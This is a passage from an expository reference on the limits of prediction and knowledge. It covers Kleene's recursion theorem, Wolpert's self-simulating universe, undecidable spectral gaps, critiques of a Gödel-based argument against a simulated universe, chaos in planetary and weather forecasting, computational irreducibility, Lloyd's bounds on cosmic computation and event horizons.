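Aerts notes that a second observer could check the first. The second would face the same problem about itself, and he compares this to using a stronger formal system to prove that a weaker one is consistent. He also infers that the outcomes of some measurements must be uncertain in themselves, however much anyone knows. This does not follow from the argument, because if a second observer can find out whether the first has D, there is a fact about whether it does.

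### Programs that can obtain their own text

It seems at first that no program could contain its own complete text. The text would have to contain a copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. But a program can *construct* its complete text without containing it. The following instruction in English shows how:

> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

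Anyone who follows this instruction writes the quoted words twice, first without quotation marks and then with them. The first copy reproduces the first half of the instruction and the second copy reproduces the second half. The result is the whole instruction, although the instruction quotes only half of itself. Self-printing programs work on the same principle, using one piece of text both as instructions and as data.

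Printing is only one of the things that a program can do with its own text. It could also count the letters or pass the text to another program. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result about this, now called the *second recursion theorem*. Suppose that f is any computable function of two inputs. There is then a program e that, for every input x, outputs f(x, e), where the second input is the program's own text. The proof uses the same device as Gödel's sentence:

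1. Write a template for a program, with one blank in it. Whatever text q someone puts in the blank, the finished program will first form the text "q with its own blank filled by q", and then compute f from the input x and that text.
2. Fill the blank in the template with the text of the template. Call the resulting program e.
3. When e runs, it forms the text "the template with its blank filled by the template". That is the text of e, so e goes on to compute f(x, e).

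John von Neumann later used essentially the same idea to design a machine that builds a copy of itself. Until then, some people had argued that no physical system could copy itself without being destroyed.

### A computer that simulates its own universe

*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) applies Kleene's theorem to whole universes. Wolpert considers a universe that consists of a computer and its surroundings and changes in steps, without chance. He makes two assumptions, both named after Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who proposed in the 1930s that certain precise definitions capture everything a mechanical procedure can calculate.

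In Wolpert's version of the *physical Church–Turing thesis*, some program can calculate the universe's state after any given number of steps from its exact starting state. The *reverse physical Church–Turing thesis* is that the universe contains a computer able to run any program, with memory that can grow as needed. If both are true, the universe contains a computer that can run the program described in the first thesis.

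If a universe satisfies the second thesis, its computer can simulate any universe that satisfies the first. Simulating its own universe poses a problem, because the exact starting state of that universe includes the computer's program, which we are still trying to write. Kleene's theorem solves this problem, as the example of a laptop that starts at 9 a.m. shows.

1. Choose a time to simulate, such as noon. Let g(w, n) be the state that the universe reaches at noon if the surroundings are in state w at 9 a.m. and the laptop starts with program n. By the first thesis, g is computable.
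2. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program n* that, for every input w, outputs g(w, n*).
3. Load n* onto the laptop and feed in the actual state of the surroundings at 9 a.m. The laptop eventually outputs the state that the universe reaches at noon if the laptop starts with n*. Since it did start with n*, this is the actual state of the universe at noon, including the contents of the laptop's memory.

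Wolpert calls this the *self-simulation lemma*. The same program works for every starting state of the surroundings, which include the person who loads it, but a different target time usually requires a different program.

The simulated universe contains a laptop that is simulating a universe, which contains another laptop, and so on. This doesn't prevent the calculation from finishing, because each simulation has made less progress than the one outside it, so the nesting has a finite depth at every moment. Suppose the laptop needs ten steps to simulate one step of the universe. After 1,000 steps, it has simulated 100. The laptop inside the simulation has then simulated 10 steps, the one inside that has simulated 1, and the next has not yet completed any.

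Wolpert also describes a laptop that does much less work. It stores the starting state of its surroundings and then only counts the steps until noon. Its own state at noon is easy to describe, because its memory contains the stored data and a counter with a known reading. After noon, it uses the stored data to calculate the state of the surroundings at noon, and adds the description of itself. Wolpert regards this as a mild form of cheating, but it satisfies the lemma and makes self-simulation look much less paradoxical. In a more blatant form of cheating, the laptop stays blank until noon and then copies the state of its surroundings. Wolpert excludes this by requiring that the laptop have no contact with the surroundings after an early stage.

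According to Wolpert, if our universe satisfies both theses, we might be simulations in a computer that we run, and it would make no sense to ask which instance of us was the real one. He does not assume that our universe satisfies either thesis, and physicists have long argued over the first, partly because of undecidable problems in physics. The second may be harder to satisfy. In his model, the computer's surroundings have a fixed, finite number of states, while its memory can grow without bound. The part that simulates the whole may therefore be able to store far more information than everything else put together. A real computer would have to build its extra memory out of matter from its surroundings.

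### Why the simulation finishes late

The laptop cannot finish its simulation of noon by noon. If it did, its memory at noon would contain a complete description of the universe at noon and nothing else, because Wolpert requires the finished output to replace everything that was in the memory before. But a complete description of the universe includes both the surroundings and the contents of the memory. If the memory held 1,000 characters and the surroundings took 50 to describe, the description would need 1,050 characters, which cannot fit into 1,000 however fast the laptop is. After noon the difficulty disappears, because the laptop then describes what its memory contained at noon, when the calculation was still under way, rather than what it contains now.

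Wolpert's computer has to write out the whole state of its world in a fixed code. The two-bit observer did not do this, so it is not a counterexample, even though it had complete knowledge of the present state of its world after the copying. Its two bits, 01, represented 011 only given the background information that B had just become a copy of C.

Svozil compares observers inside the universe to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who writes his autobiography more slowly than he lives it and admits that the gap will grow. He also quotes Wolpert's 2001 conclusion that the universe cannot contain a computer able to process information as fast as the universe does.

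Wolpert's theorem about inference devices holds even for answers given after the event. The laptop does not violate the theorem, because it describes its own state at noon, when it was still calculating, not its state when it delivers its answer.

### Having a program, knowing a state and computing a future

At noon, then, the laptop can have the full text of its program, but that is far less than its complete state, which also includes counters, intermediate results and half-written output. These change as the program runs, while its text stays the same. A self-printing program prints the same text every time it runs, so the printout contains no information about the computer's current state.

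The laptop also can't distinguish all the states that the universe might be in at noon. Breuer's theorem applies to it, as to any other observer, as long as something outside the laptop could be different without the laptop being different. If the laptop finishes at 6 p.m., it has a complete description of the universe at noon, but it still can't distinguish all the states that the universe might be in at 6 p.m. It can have the earlier description because its own starting state was fixed in advance and it received the starting state of everything else. The program n* plays the same role as the blank bit B in the three-bit world.

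The laptop can still make many ordinary predictions in advance. The proof that it must be late depends on including its own memory in the description. If the laptop is isolated from its surroundings and has a fast method for calculating planetary orbits, it may have worked out by 9.01 where Jupiter will be at noon. It could even calculate the entire state of its surroundings early if they were simple enough. But if someone connects it to a box that does the opposite of what it predicts, the laptop is no longer isolated, and it may be unable to announce a correct prediction.

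The lemma doesn't specify how the laptop would get its data. It needs the exact state of everything else at 9 a.m., including the person typing. In Wolpert's model, a suitable computer can read this in. But reading data is a physical interaction, and the laws of physics may restrict what it can transfer, as they do in the particle model of Gonda and colleagues. So even if a universe satisfied the first thesis and contained a computer with unlimited memory, its laws might still prevent that computer from ever obtaining the starting state for its simulation.

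## Do undecidable problems rule out a complete theory of physics?

A theory of physics could be complete in the sense that it states all the laws of nature, or in the stronger sense that it also gives us a way to work out every consequence of those laws. In his 2002 lecture, Hawking used a sense between these two, in which the laws are complete if they let us predict the future as accurately as we like from the state of the universe at one time.

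### A world whose laws are fully known

The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, a toy universe made of an infinite grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Those are all the laws of this universe, and they meet Hawking's definition. Given a finite starting pattern, anyone can apply the rules to work out exactly what the grid will look like after any number of steps.

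However, some patterns in Life work as computers that can run any program. One can build a pattern that runs a given program and settles into a fixed arrangement only if the program halts. A general method for predicting whether patterns ever settle would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists, and the laws of Life are complete only in the first sense.

The trouble comes from the word "ever". Hawking separates the same two kinds of question with an example about wooden blocks. He asks whether you can always divide an even number of blocks into two piles, neither of which can be arranged in a rectangle. This is Goldbach's conjecture in physical form. Hawking grants that a failure to prove it would be incompleteness of a sort, but not the kind he has in mind, because a finite number of trials answers the question for any particular number of blocks.

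Running a program for a long time doesn't generally show whether it will ever halt. Among programs of a given length that do halt, there is a maximum running time. If we knew that maximum, we could run any program of that length slightly longer and, if it was still running, conclude that it would never halt. But Svozil explains that the maximum eventually grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, so we can't calculate from the length how long to wait.

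There is also a limit on discovering the laws. Svozil cites a theorem by E. Mark Gold that no mechanical method can find the rule behind every computable process by observing it. For example, suppose a program tries to predict each digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits before it. The sequence in which every digit is the opposite of the program's prediction follows a computable rule, but the program gets every digit wrong. Gold's theorem rules out a method that works for all possible laws, but leaves open whether scientists can find the laws of the actual universe.

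### A material that encodes the halting problem

Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) showed in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that undecidable questions also arise in models that physicists use for matter, not just in Life, which was designed as a game.

The *ground state* of a quantum system is the state with the lowest possible energy. The *spectral gap* is the difference between that energy and the next lowest. It determines much of how a material behaves when it is very cold. If there is a gap, distant parts of the material are only weakly correlated. A material can undergo a phase transition when its gap closes.

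Cubitt and colleagues consider particles on a square grid, where each particle interacts only with its neighbours and the interactions are the same everywhere. A few finite tables of numbers describe such a material completely. The material is *gapped* if it has a single ground state and the energy difference between that state and the next stays above some fixed amount however large the grid is. It is *gapless* if, on an infinite grid, a continuous range of energies begins at the lowest one. Cubitt and colleagues prove that no program can determine from the tables which kind a material is, even if the material is guaranteed to be one or the other.

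For every number n, "Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" constructs a material that is gapped if a universal computer halts on input n and gapless if it does not.

1. The strengths of the interactions encode the number n.
2. The interactions are such that the ground state contains the whole history of the computation on n, with all of its steps superposed. This idea goes back to the physicist Richard Feynman.
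3. The halting step carries an energy cost, so the ground state has more energy if the computation halts. But on a larger grid the history is longer and the halting step is a smaller part of it, so the extra energy shrinks towards zero.
4. To make up for this, further interactions force the grid into a pattern found by the mathematician Raphael Robinson. The pattern never repeats exactly, but it contains squares of many sizes, each size four times as wide as the one before. A separate copy of the computation runs along an edge of every square. If the computation halts, every square large enough for it to finish adds a small cost. The number of such squares grows with the area of the grid, so the total cost grows without limit.
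5. Finally, Cubitt and colleagues combine all this with a material already known to be gapless, and add one simple state with energy 0. If the computation halts, all the other states end up at least 1 unit of energy above the simple state, so there is a gap. If it never halts, the continuous energies of the gapless material reach down to the bottom, so there is no gap.

The result also limits what can be proved. When the computation searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in the set theory ZF, the corresponding material is gapless if and only if ZF is consistent. ZF can prove this equivalence, so if it also proved that the material is gapless, it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it cannot do that if it is consistent. Someone who believes that ZF is consistent should still believe that the material is gapless.

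### Finite samples

No real material is infinite. A finite grid has finitely many energy levels, and a computer with enough time and memory can calculate them to any accuracy. So the question that no program can answer in general is about an idealised, infinite material.

Physicists use this idealisation because real samples contain so many atoms that they usually behave as if they were infinite. They calculate the gap for a series of small grids and extrapolate. Extrapolation can fail in the materials of Cubitt and colleagues, because a material may look more and more gapless as the grid grows, until a gap of 1 suddenly appears at some size. No program can calculate that size in general. If one could, we could find out whether the computation halts by running it for a correspondingly long time.

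Physicists do face conflicting evidence of this kind, though not necessarily for this reason. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model magnet whose atoms form a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons. Large simulations gave strong evidence of a gap, but later ones found signs that there was none, and the question is still open. Nobody has shown that it is undecidable. Physicists have proved that some other models have a gap and that some do not, so the general theorem is no reason to give up on a particular case.

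Xu and colleagues also remove a possible weakness in the earlier result, which is that the gap of a finite sample can depend on what happens at its edges. They define a gap using only the infinite system and prove that it is undecidable too, even for particles in a single line. But they also give an algorithm that produces a decreasing series of upper bounds that approach the true gap. For the kagome magnet, it gives an upper bound of 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbours. No program can determine in general how close the current bound is to the true value. If the bound is 0.01 after a year of calculation, the gap could be anywhere from zero to 0.01.

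The undecidable materials are also highly artificial, and Cubitt and colleagues did not know whether they would stay undecidable after small changes. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) show that a small change removes the undecidability from an earlier one-dimensional construction. In that construction, the particles form segments separated by markers, and each segment contains a copy of the computation. Forming a segment lowers the energy, but the reduction becomes extremely small as the segment gets longer. If each marker adds a fixed amount of energy, however tiny, forming long segments no longer lowers the total energy, so computations that take very long to halt no longer affect whether there is a gap. Checking chains up to a certain finite length is then enough to determine whether there is one.

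Real materials always contain small imperfections, so this is some reason to doubt that undecidable gaps occur in nature. The evidence is limited because it covers one family of models and one kind of change. In any case, a real sample is finite, and we can't calculate its gap because the calculation is too large.

### What Hawking and Müller make of Gödel

Hawking once expected physicists to find an ultimate theory soon, but by 2002 he doubted that a finite number of statements could express one. The leading candidate, M-theory, was a collection of theories that each worked only in some situations, which reminded him of Gödel's theorem.

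Hawking's main argument rests on the physical limits of storing information. A model of the universe has to be stored in something, such as an arrangement of particles, and storing it takes energy. Energy has mass, so storing too much information in one place would create a black hole. He and Jacob Bekenstein had found that the information in a black hole is proportional to its surface area, which limits how much a region can hold. But existing theories describe a quantum state at every point of space, which would require an infinite density of information. Hawking expected even a theory that respected the limit to be incomplete.

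The limit on storage matters for anyone inside the universe who wants to write down its complete state. It matters much less for writing down the laws, which may be short even if the state is enormous, as they are in Conway's Game of Life. Gödel's theorem adds little to the argument, and Hawking uses it only as an analogy.

In *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories*, Ben-Ya'acov (2019) takes the analogy literally. He argues that a theory of the whole universe must describe the observers in it, so it refers to itself and must be incomplete, and therefore cannot be deterministic. Conway's Game of Life is a counterexample. A computer built in Life can store the rules of Life and use them to make predictions, so Life can contain a model of itself. Yet its rules are fully stated and deterministic. Gödel's theorem limits what one can prove about such a universe, but it does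 not make the universe random.

Hawking ended his lecture by saying that he was glad the search for understanding would never end. The physicist Markus Müller is optimistic for a different reason. In *Undecidability and unpredictability* (2020), he argues that some unanswerable questions have no answer to find. Mathematicians, for example, tried for about two thousand years to derive Euclid's postulate about parallel lines from his other axioms. In the nineteenth century they learned that this was impossible, because the other axioms hold in several kinds of geometry. In some of them there is exactly one parallel to a line through a given point, and in others there are none or many. The other axioms describe only what these geometries have in common, which does not include the number of parallels. Müller therefore sees a proof of undecidability as a discovery about the structure that the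 axioms describe.

Müller sees a similar pattern in physics. According to special relativity, the question of whether two distant events happened at the same time has no answer until one specifies a frame of reference. He suggests that the question of an electron's exact position before anyone measures it may also have no answer. He grants that Gödel's results do not apply directly to the physical world and concludes that we can know "what there is to know".

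This is convincing for geometry but less so for the halting problem. If a program halts, PA can prove that it does. So if PA can't settle whether a program halts, the program never halts, and the question has an answer. Müller could reply that the natural numbers are not fully definite. But then it would also be indefinite whether a program stops after finitely many steps, and so would what counts as a proof, since a proof is a finite list of statements. He seems right that a proof of undecidability is real knowledge, but it doesn't follow that every undecidable question lacks an answer.

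### Does incompleteness rule out a simulated universe?

Hawking's lecture also inspired a much stronger claim. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that reality contains something no algorithm can capture, and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation. Their argument has five steps.

1. A final theory of physics would be a formal system. It would have finitely many axioms and mechanical rules, be consistent, and be able to express arithmetic. Space and time would follow from it.
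2. By Gödel's theorems, the theory could not prove every truth in its own language, or its own consistency. By Tarski's theorem, it could not define its own truth.
3. Some of the truths it could not prove are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a particular black hole.
4. Every fact must have an adequate explanation. Since the theory cannot explain these facts, there must be a further layer of reality that does. Faizal and colleagues represent it by a "truth predicate" whose axioms no program can list, and call the enlarged theory a "Meta-Theory of Everything".
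5. A simulation runs an algorithm, so it would leave this layer out. The universe is therefore not a simulation.

Ben-Ya'acov reports that some critics reject the first step because they think physics may need only simpler kinds of mathematics, such as geometry, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. But a theory that can describe computers with unlimited memory can express the claim that a given computer halts, which is enough for incompleteness. The first two steps are therefore reasonable if the universe allows such computers.

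The argument goes wrong at the third step. A Gödel sentence is a statement about whole numbers, and Faizal and colleagues do not derive any fact about a black hole from one. They also misread a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, taking it to mean that a theory cannot decide any statement above a certain level of complexity. The theorem concerns only statements that a particular number has no description shorter than a given length, which a theory cannot prove once that length passes a certain limit. PA still proves *n* = *n* for every number *n*, including numbers whose shortest description is enormous.

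A better candidate for an unprovable physical fact involves a machine built to search for a contradiction in the final theory. If the theory is consistent, the machine will never find one, but the theory cannot prove this. If the universe is a simulation, the simulated machine will also search forever, so the simulation reproduces this fact without anyone having to prove it.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, makes this objection in general terms. A process can run even if some statements about it cannot be proved. For example, a computer can run Life step by step without settling whether a pattern will stabilise. According to Redden, incompleteness would prevent a simulation only if nature had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next. That would be *hypercomputation*, a physical process that computes what no ordinary program can. Redden also claims that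 the Church–Turing thesis shows hypercomputers to be physically impossible, but this claim assumes the point at issue. The main objection does not need it, because the burden is on Faizal and colleagues to show that hypercomputation occurs.

Undecidable problems in physics, including the spectral gap problem, have been offered as empirical evidence against a complete theory. These problems are undecidable only as infinite families. For any single material, either a program that just prints "gapped" or one that just prints "gapless" gives the right answer, even if we don't know which. So no experiment on one material could reveal a property that no algorithm can compute.

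The extra layer would not make the theory complete either. McCullough's argument about set theory with every truth of arithmetic added also applies here. If the new truth predicate picks out all the truths of the original theory, the enlarged language can describe the enlarged theory's own theorems, so the enlarged theory has unprovable truths of its own. *Discussion on Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, a comment in the journal that published the original argument, accepts the conclusion about simulation but recommends giving up the demand for completeness. Smith and Stocks (2026) are harsher in *The Meta-Theory of Everything and The Retreat into Mysticism*.

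Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) have published a reply, but to a different letter. In *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, Khan (2026) praised their work and urged them to make clear that the non-algorithmic layer belongs to nature and not to human minds. They agree. They maintain that nature contains unprovable truths in the same way that it contains solutions to Einstein's equations, and that the only alternative is an inconsistent reality. They do not discuss the difference between proving and running. They also leave out the most obvious possibility, that the world is consistent and follows computable laws, but our theory of it, like every theory of arithmetic, cannot prove everything that is true.

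### If nature did solve an undecidable problem

Imagine a lamp that flashes once a second. Its *n*th flash is green if program number *n* eventually halts, and red if it does not. No ordinary program could calculate the colours of all its flashes. In a universe with such a lamp, the physical Church–Turing thesis would be false, and no ordinary computer could simulate that universe. A computer with an oracle for the halting problem still might, so the universe could be a simulation run on such a computer.

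It would be hard to find out that a lamp was of this kind. We could confirm any green flash by running the program until it halted, but for many of the red ones we could only keep waiting. An ordinary program with a stored list of colours could also produce any finite record of flashes, so we would need a well-tested theory from which the lamp's behaviour followed. An infinite slab of the material that Cubitt and colleagues describe would also encode the answer to a halting problem, but nobody can build one, and a finite slab would not be enough.

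Even the lamp would not rule out a complete theory in the first sense, since a single sentence was enough to state the law it follows. However, the inhabitants of the lamp's universe could not calculate all the consequences of that law with ordinary computers. Connecting those computers to the lamp would help, but, as with any oracle, the connected machines could not solve their own halting problem.

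## Which limits come only from size, speed and precision?

No computer, however powerful, can solve every version of the halting problem. Most failed forecasts have more ordinary causes, such as sparse measurements, imprecise instruments and slow computers. A limit is of this practical kind if unlimited resources would remove it.

### How a small error ruins a forecast

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. An error that starts at size δ₀ grows after time t to about

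> δ₀ × e^(λt)

where λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, measures how fast errors grow. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of at most Δ, Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the time for which the forecast stays useful as about

> T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in precision adds only the same fixed amount of time.

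For example, Laskar (2012) reports in *Is the Solar System stable?* that an error in the inner planets' positions grows about tenfold every 10 million years. If astronomers are wrong by 15 metres about where the Earth is today, they will be wrong by about 150 metres in 10 million years. In 100 million years the error will reach about 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the forecast will give no idea where the Earth is in its orbit. If errors keep growing at this rate, longer forecasts need the following precision.

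| Length of forecast | Largest error allowed in the Earth's position today |
|---|---|
| 100 million years | 15 metres |
| 150 million years | 0.15 millimetres |
| 200 million years | 1.5 nanometres, the width of a few atoms |
| 460 million years | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, about the Planck length |

The *Planck length* is the scale at which physicists expect existing theories of gravity to fail. Even a forecast for 5 billion years needs only about 500 digits for each number. Nobody could measure that many digits, although storing them would be easy.

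Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau therefore estimated probabilities. In work published in 2009, they ran 2,501 simulations of the next 5 billion years. According to Science News' *Solar system's future could be bumpy*, the only difference between the runs was the size of Mercury's orbit, which changed by 0.38 millimetres from one run to the next. In about 1 per cent of them, Mercury's orbit became elongated enough for the planet to hit Venus or the Sun. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) gives the final count, which includes runs that finished after publication. The eccentricity of Mercury's orbit, which is about 0.2 today and would be 0 if the orbit were a circle, passed 0.9 in 21 runs, and Mercury hit Venus or the Sun in 15 of these.

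Some things remain predictable in a chaotic system. The Earth's orbit stayed stable in all 1,600 simulations in *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015). The chance of a collision also depends strongly on the physical laws assumed. Laskar found that leaving out general relativity raises it from about 1 per cent to 60 per cent.

But the odds depend on what the model includes. About 19 stars pass within 3.3 light-years of the Sun every million years. When Kaib and Raymond (2025) included passing stars in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, the odds that Mercury's orbit becomes unstable rose by 50 to 80 per cent. This is an example of Ismael's point that something left out of the model can always interfere.

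With exact data and unlimited computing power, a forecaster could predict the planets' motions for as long as Newton's and Einstein's equations hold. Ordinary chaos therefore limits prediction severely in practice, but not in principle.

### A stricter limit on weather forecasts

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some fluids are harder to predict than ordinary chaotic systems. Two nearly identical states of such a fluid would become completely different within a time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". *Beyond chaos* (2025) stresses the contrast with ordinary chaos, where a smaller initial error always lengthens this time.

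Air moves in eddies of many sizes, and small eddies change faster than large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half the size of another turns over in about 63% of the time. Suppose an error takes 24 hours to spread from patterns 500 kilometres across to patterns 1,000 kilometres across. It then takes about 15 hours to spread from 250 to 500 kilometres, 9.5 hours from 125 to 250, and so on. Infinitely many such stages add up to only about 65 hours, so measuring smaller and smaller eddies can't extend the forecast beyond that.

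In real air, friction smooths out eddies below a certain size. For errors smaller than this, the formula for ordinary chaos applies again, but reducing the error extends the forecast very little. With a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies up to a kilometre across, the estimates of Valadão and colleagues imply that adding 100 seconds to the forecast would require a starting error about 10^13,700 times smaller. The random motion of molecules would also matter long before the error became that small.

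Lorenz's proposal also shows that "unlimited precision" can mean either an error as small as we like, but never zero, or no error at all. In a fluid with ever smaller eddies, a forecaster with the first kind of precision would still fail after a fixed time. Lorenz called such fluids "formally deterministic", so a forecaster with exactly correct data might succeed. In real air, if we set quantum effects aside, even the first kind would be enough, so the limit is practical.

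Meteorologists have usually put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge this figure using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They started the model from recorded weather, compared its forecast with what happened next, and repeatedly adjusted the starting data to reduce the error. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent on average. In 61 of these cases, which they adjusted over longer periods, the forecasts still had some skill at 33 days.

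Nobody can use this method to forecast, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance. The adjustments may also partly correct GraphCast's faults, since they reduced the error of a second model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21 per cent.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report that tiny errors do not grow rapidly in AI weather models, and attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. When they ran a version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward one hour at a time instead of 24, tiny errors did grow rapidly, and useful forecasts shortened from 9.3 days to 2. GraphCast may therefore stay on track for a month partly because it lacks the error growth that Lorenz thought sets the limit. The two-week figure looks less secure than it did, but these results do not show how to exceed it in advance.

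### Processes without a shortcut

Perfect data does not help a forecaster whose calculation finishes after the event. Some processes have shortcuts that let us predict them without simulating every step. In Conway's Game of Life, a small pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after 4 million steps it will be a million cells away along the diagonal. In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term *computational irreducibility* to describe processes with no such shortcut, where the quickest way to predict the outcome is to simulate every step or let the process run.

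Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that, roughly, computers can solve more problems if they have substantially more time. This result, the *time hierarchy theorem*, means that shortcuts cannot always exist. The proof resembles that of the halting theorem, with a limit on running time added.

1. Write a program D that receives the text of any program p. If the text is n characters long, D runs p on that same text, but stops after n³ steps of its own.
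2. If p has answered "yes" or "no" by then, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise D answers "no".
3. Suppose that some program p always gives the same answers as D but needs only about n² steps. Imitating p takes D somewhat longer than p itself would take. But we can pad p with idle text that does nothing, which makes n larger, and n³ eventually outgrows n² by enough to let D finish.
4. D then gives the opposite of p's answer, which contradicts the supposition. So no program can do in about n² steps what D does in n³.

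This rules out a general method for predicting computations much faster than they run. If a program could predict the result of any t-step computation in about √t steps, it could find D's answer in about n^1.5 steps, which is fewer than n².

The theorem does not show which natural processes lack a shortcut. A Life pattern can run D, so Life as a whole has no drastic shortcut, although gliders have one. It is plausible but unproven that the weather or a human brain is irreducible.

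The theorem is as certain as the halting theorem, but it limits the number of steps, not seconds. If an outside computer runs a thousand times faster than a process, it can simulate every step and still finish early, so computational irreducibility is a practical limit. More speed does not help a computer that has to include its own memory in the forecast, as we saw with the laptop that simulates its universe.

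### How much computing the universe allows

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Lloyd estimated how far better computers could raise these limits. He concluded that all the matter in the observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations on about 10^90 bits since the Big Bang.

The first figure comes from a theorem of quantum physics that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Lloyd estimated the energy of all the matter from which light has had time to reach us, calculated the maximum rate for that energy, and multiplied it by the age of the universe. For the second figure, he counted the distinct states this matter could be in if all of it became radiation, the form with the most possible states.

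The estimate assumes the standard Big Bang model, with an average density of about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about 10 billion years. It ignores factors of two or three. If gravity can also store information, the number of bits rises to about 10¹²⁰, but Lloyd treats this figure as provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity.

Exponential growth soon exceeds even these large numbers. A row of 300 switches has about 2 × 10^90 possible settings, so a table with one bit for each setting would not fit in 10^90 bits. Trying every setting of 400 switches would take more than 10^120 operations. Lloyd's figures are also the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the observable universe directly, so no smaller computer could do it in full detail.

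### Light that never arrives

Astronomers can see only as far as light has had time to travel since the Big Bang. This boundary, the *particle horizon*, moves outwards as the universe ages, so later astronomers can see farther.

A second boundary, the *event horizon*, exists because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The further away a region is, the faster the expansion carries it from us. Suppose the speed is H × d, where d is the distance and H is a constant. Light that sets out towards us moves through its own region at speed c, so its distance from us changes at the rate

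> H × d − c.

If d is less than c/H, this rate is negative and the light gets closer. If d is greater than c/H, the light gets farther away even though it is heading straight for us. As its distance grows, the expansion carries it away even faster, so it never arrives.

In our universe H is still falling slowly, so some light that expansion at first carries away from us eventually reaches us. The event horizon is therefore roughly 17 billion light-years away, a little further than c/H, which is about 14 billion. At 20 billion light-years, space recedes at about 1.4 times the speed of light. Relativity allows this because it limits how fast things move through space, not how fast space expands. We can still see some galaxies at such distances by light they emitted when they were closer. But if the expansion keeps accelerating, we will never see what is happening in them now.

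### Limits that the laws of physics impose

The event horizon meets both definitions from the start of this reference. It is practical because it limits our reach, and principled because unlimited memory and computing power would not remove it. It seems better to group such limits separately. If we are right about the laws of physics, no technology will ever overcome them, but they are not logically necessary. Physicists can describe a universe without an event horizon, such as one that does not expand, without contradiction. Wolpert's theorem, by contrast, would apply to devices under any laws of physics, because its proof does not depend on those laws.

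Bounds on storage belong in this group too. A computer with unlimited memory would require different physical laws, since under ours, packing too much information into one place would create a black hole. Lloyd's totals grow with the square of the universe's age, but if the expansion accelerates forever, the event horizon settles at a fixed size. The same black-hole reasoning then suggests that the region inside it can never hold more than about 10^122 bits.

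In that case our universe could not contain a computer whose memory grows without bound, which Wolpert's self-simulating universe requires. Every real computer would have finitely many states, so a large enough hypothetical computer outside the universe could determine whether any of them ever halts, and we would reach the limits set by physics long before those set by the halting theorem.

Precision may also have a limit of this kind. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, simulated 1,212 arrangements of three bodies that start at rest and fall towards each other. They ran each simulation forwards and then backwards to see whether it returned to its starting point. At ordinary computer precision about half did not, and greater precision reduced this share only slowly. For three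 black holes about 3 light-years apart, each a million times as massive as the Sun, they estimate that up to 5 per cent of such systems would need an accuracy finer than the Planck length to return to their starting point.

Boekholt and colleagues call these systems "fundamentally unpredictable". That claim is stronger than their simulations support, which use Newton's laws, under which positions are exact and determine the whole future. Whether the claim is true depends on whether positions in nature are defined more finely than the Planck length, and physicists have no established theory of that scale.

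Müller would probably say that a question about such a position has no answer, as he suggests for the exact position of an electron before anyone measures it. If so, there would be nothing more to know about the position once we knew it to within a Planck length. It is much less plausible that questions about what lies beyond the event horizon have no answer. Astronomers in a galaxy there could see their own stars, even though the light those stars give off today will never reach us.

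## Can we use our own reasoning to show that our reasoning is reliable?

Astronomers believe in the event horizon because of what they have seen, remembered and inferred. A sceptic may ask why we should trust sight, memory and inference at all. Better instruments would not settle the question, because we would need the same faculties to read them and interpret the results.

### An old choice between three bad options

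The Pyrrhonian sceptics of ancient Greece pointed out that whenever someone gives a reason for a belief, one can ask for a reason for that reason. The reasons may go on without end, return to a reason already given, or stop at a claim with no reason behind it. None of these seems to justify the original belief. Nobody can complete an endless chain, and circular reasoning assumes what is in dispute. If we may stop at one unsupported claim, it is unclear why we could not stop at any other.

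The *problem of the criterion* raises the same difficulty about sources of belief, such as sight or memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* derives it from two plausible assumptions. One is that we can know a belief is true only if we first know that its source is reliable. The other is that we can know a source is reliable only if we first know that some beliefs from it are true. For example, you could check your eyesight by touching the things you see. But this helps only if you already know that touch is reliable, and to check touch you need another source. People have only a few sources of belief, so you will soon be relying on one you were trying to check.

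The Pyrrhonians responded by suspending judgement. Almost everyone else has tried to defend either a starting point or some kind of circle.

### Hume on induction

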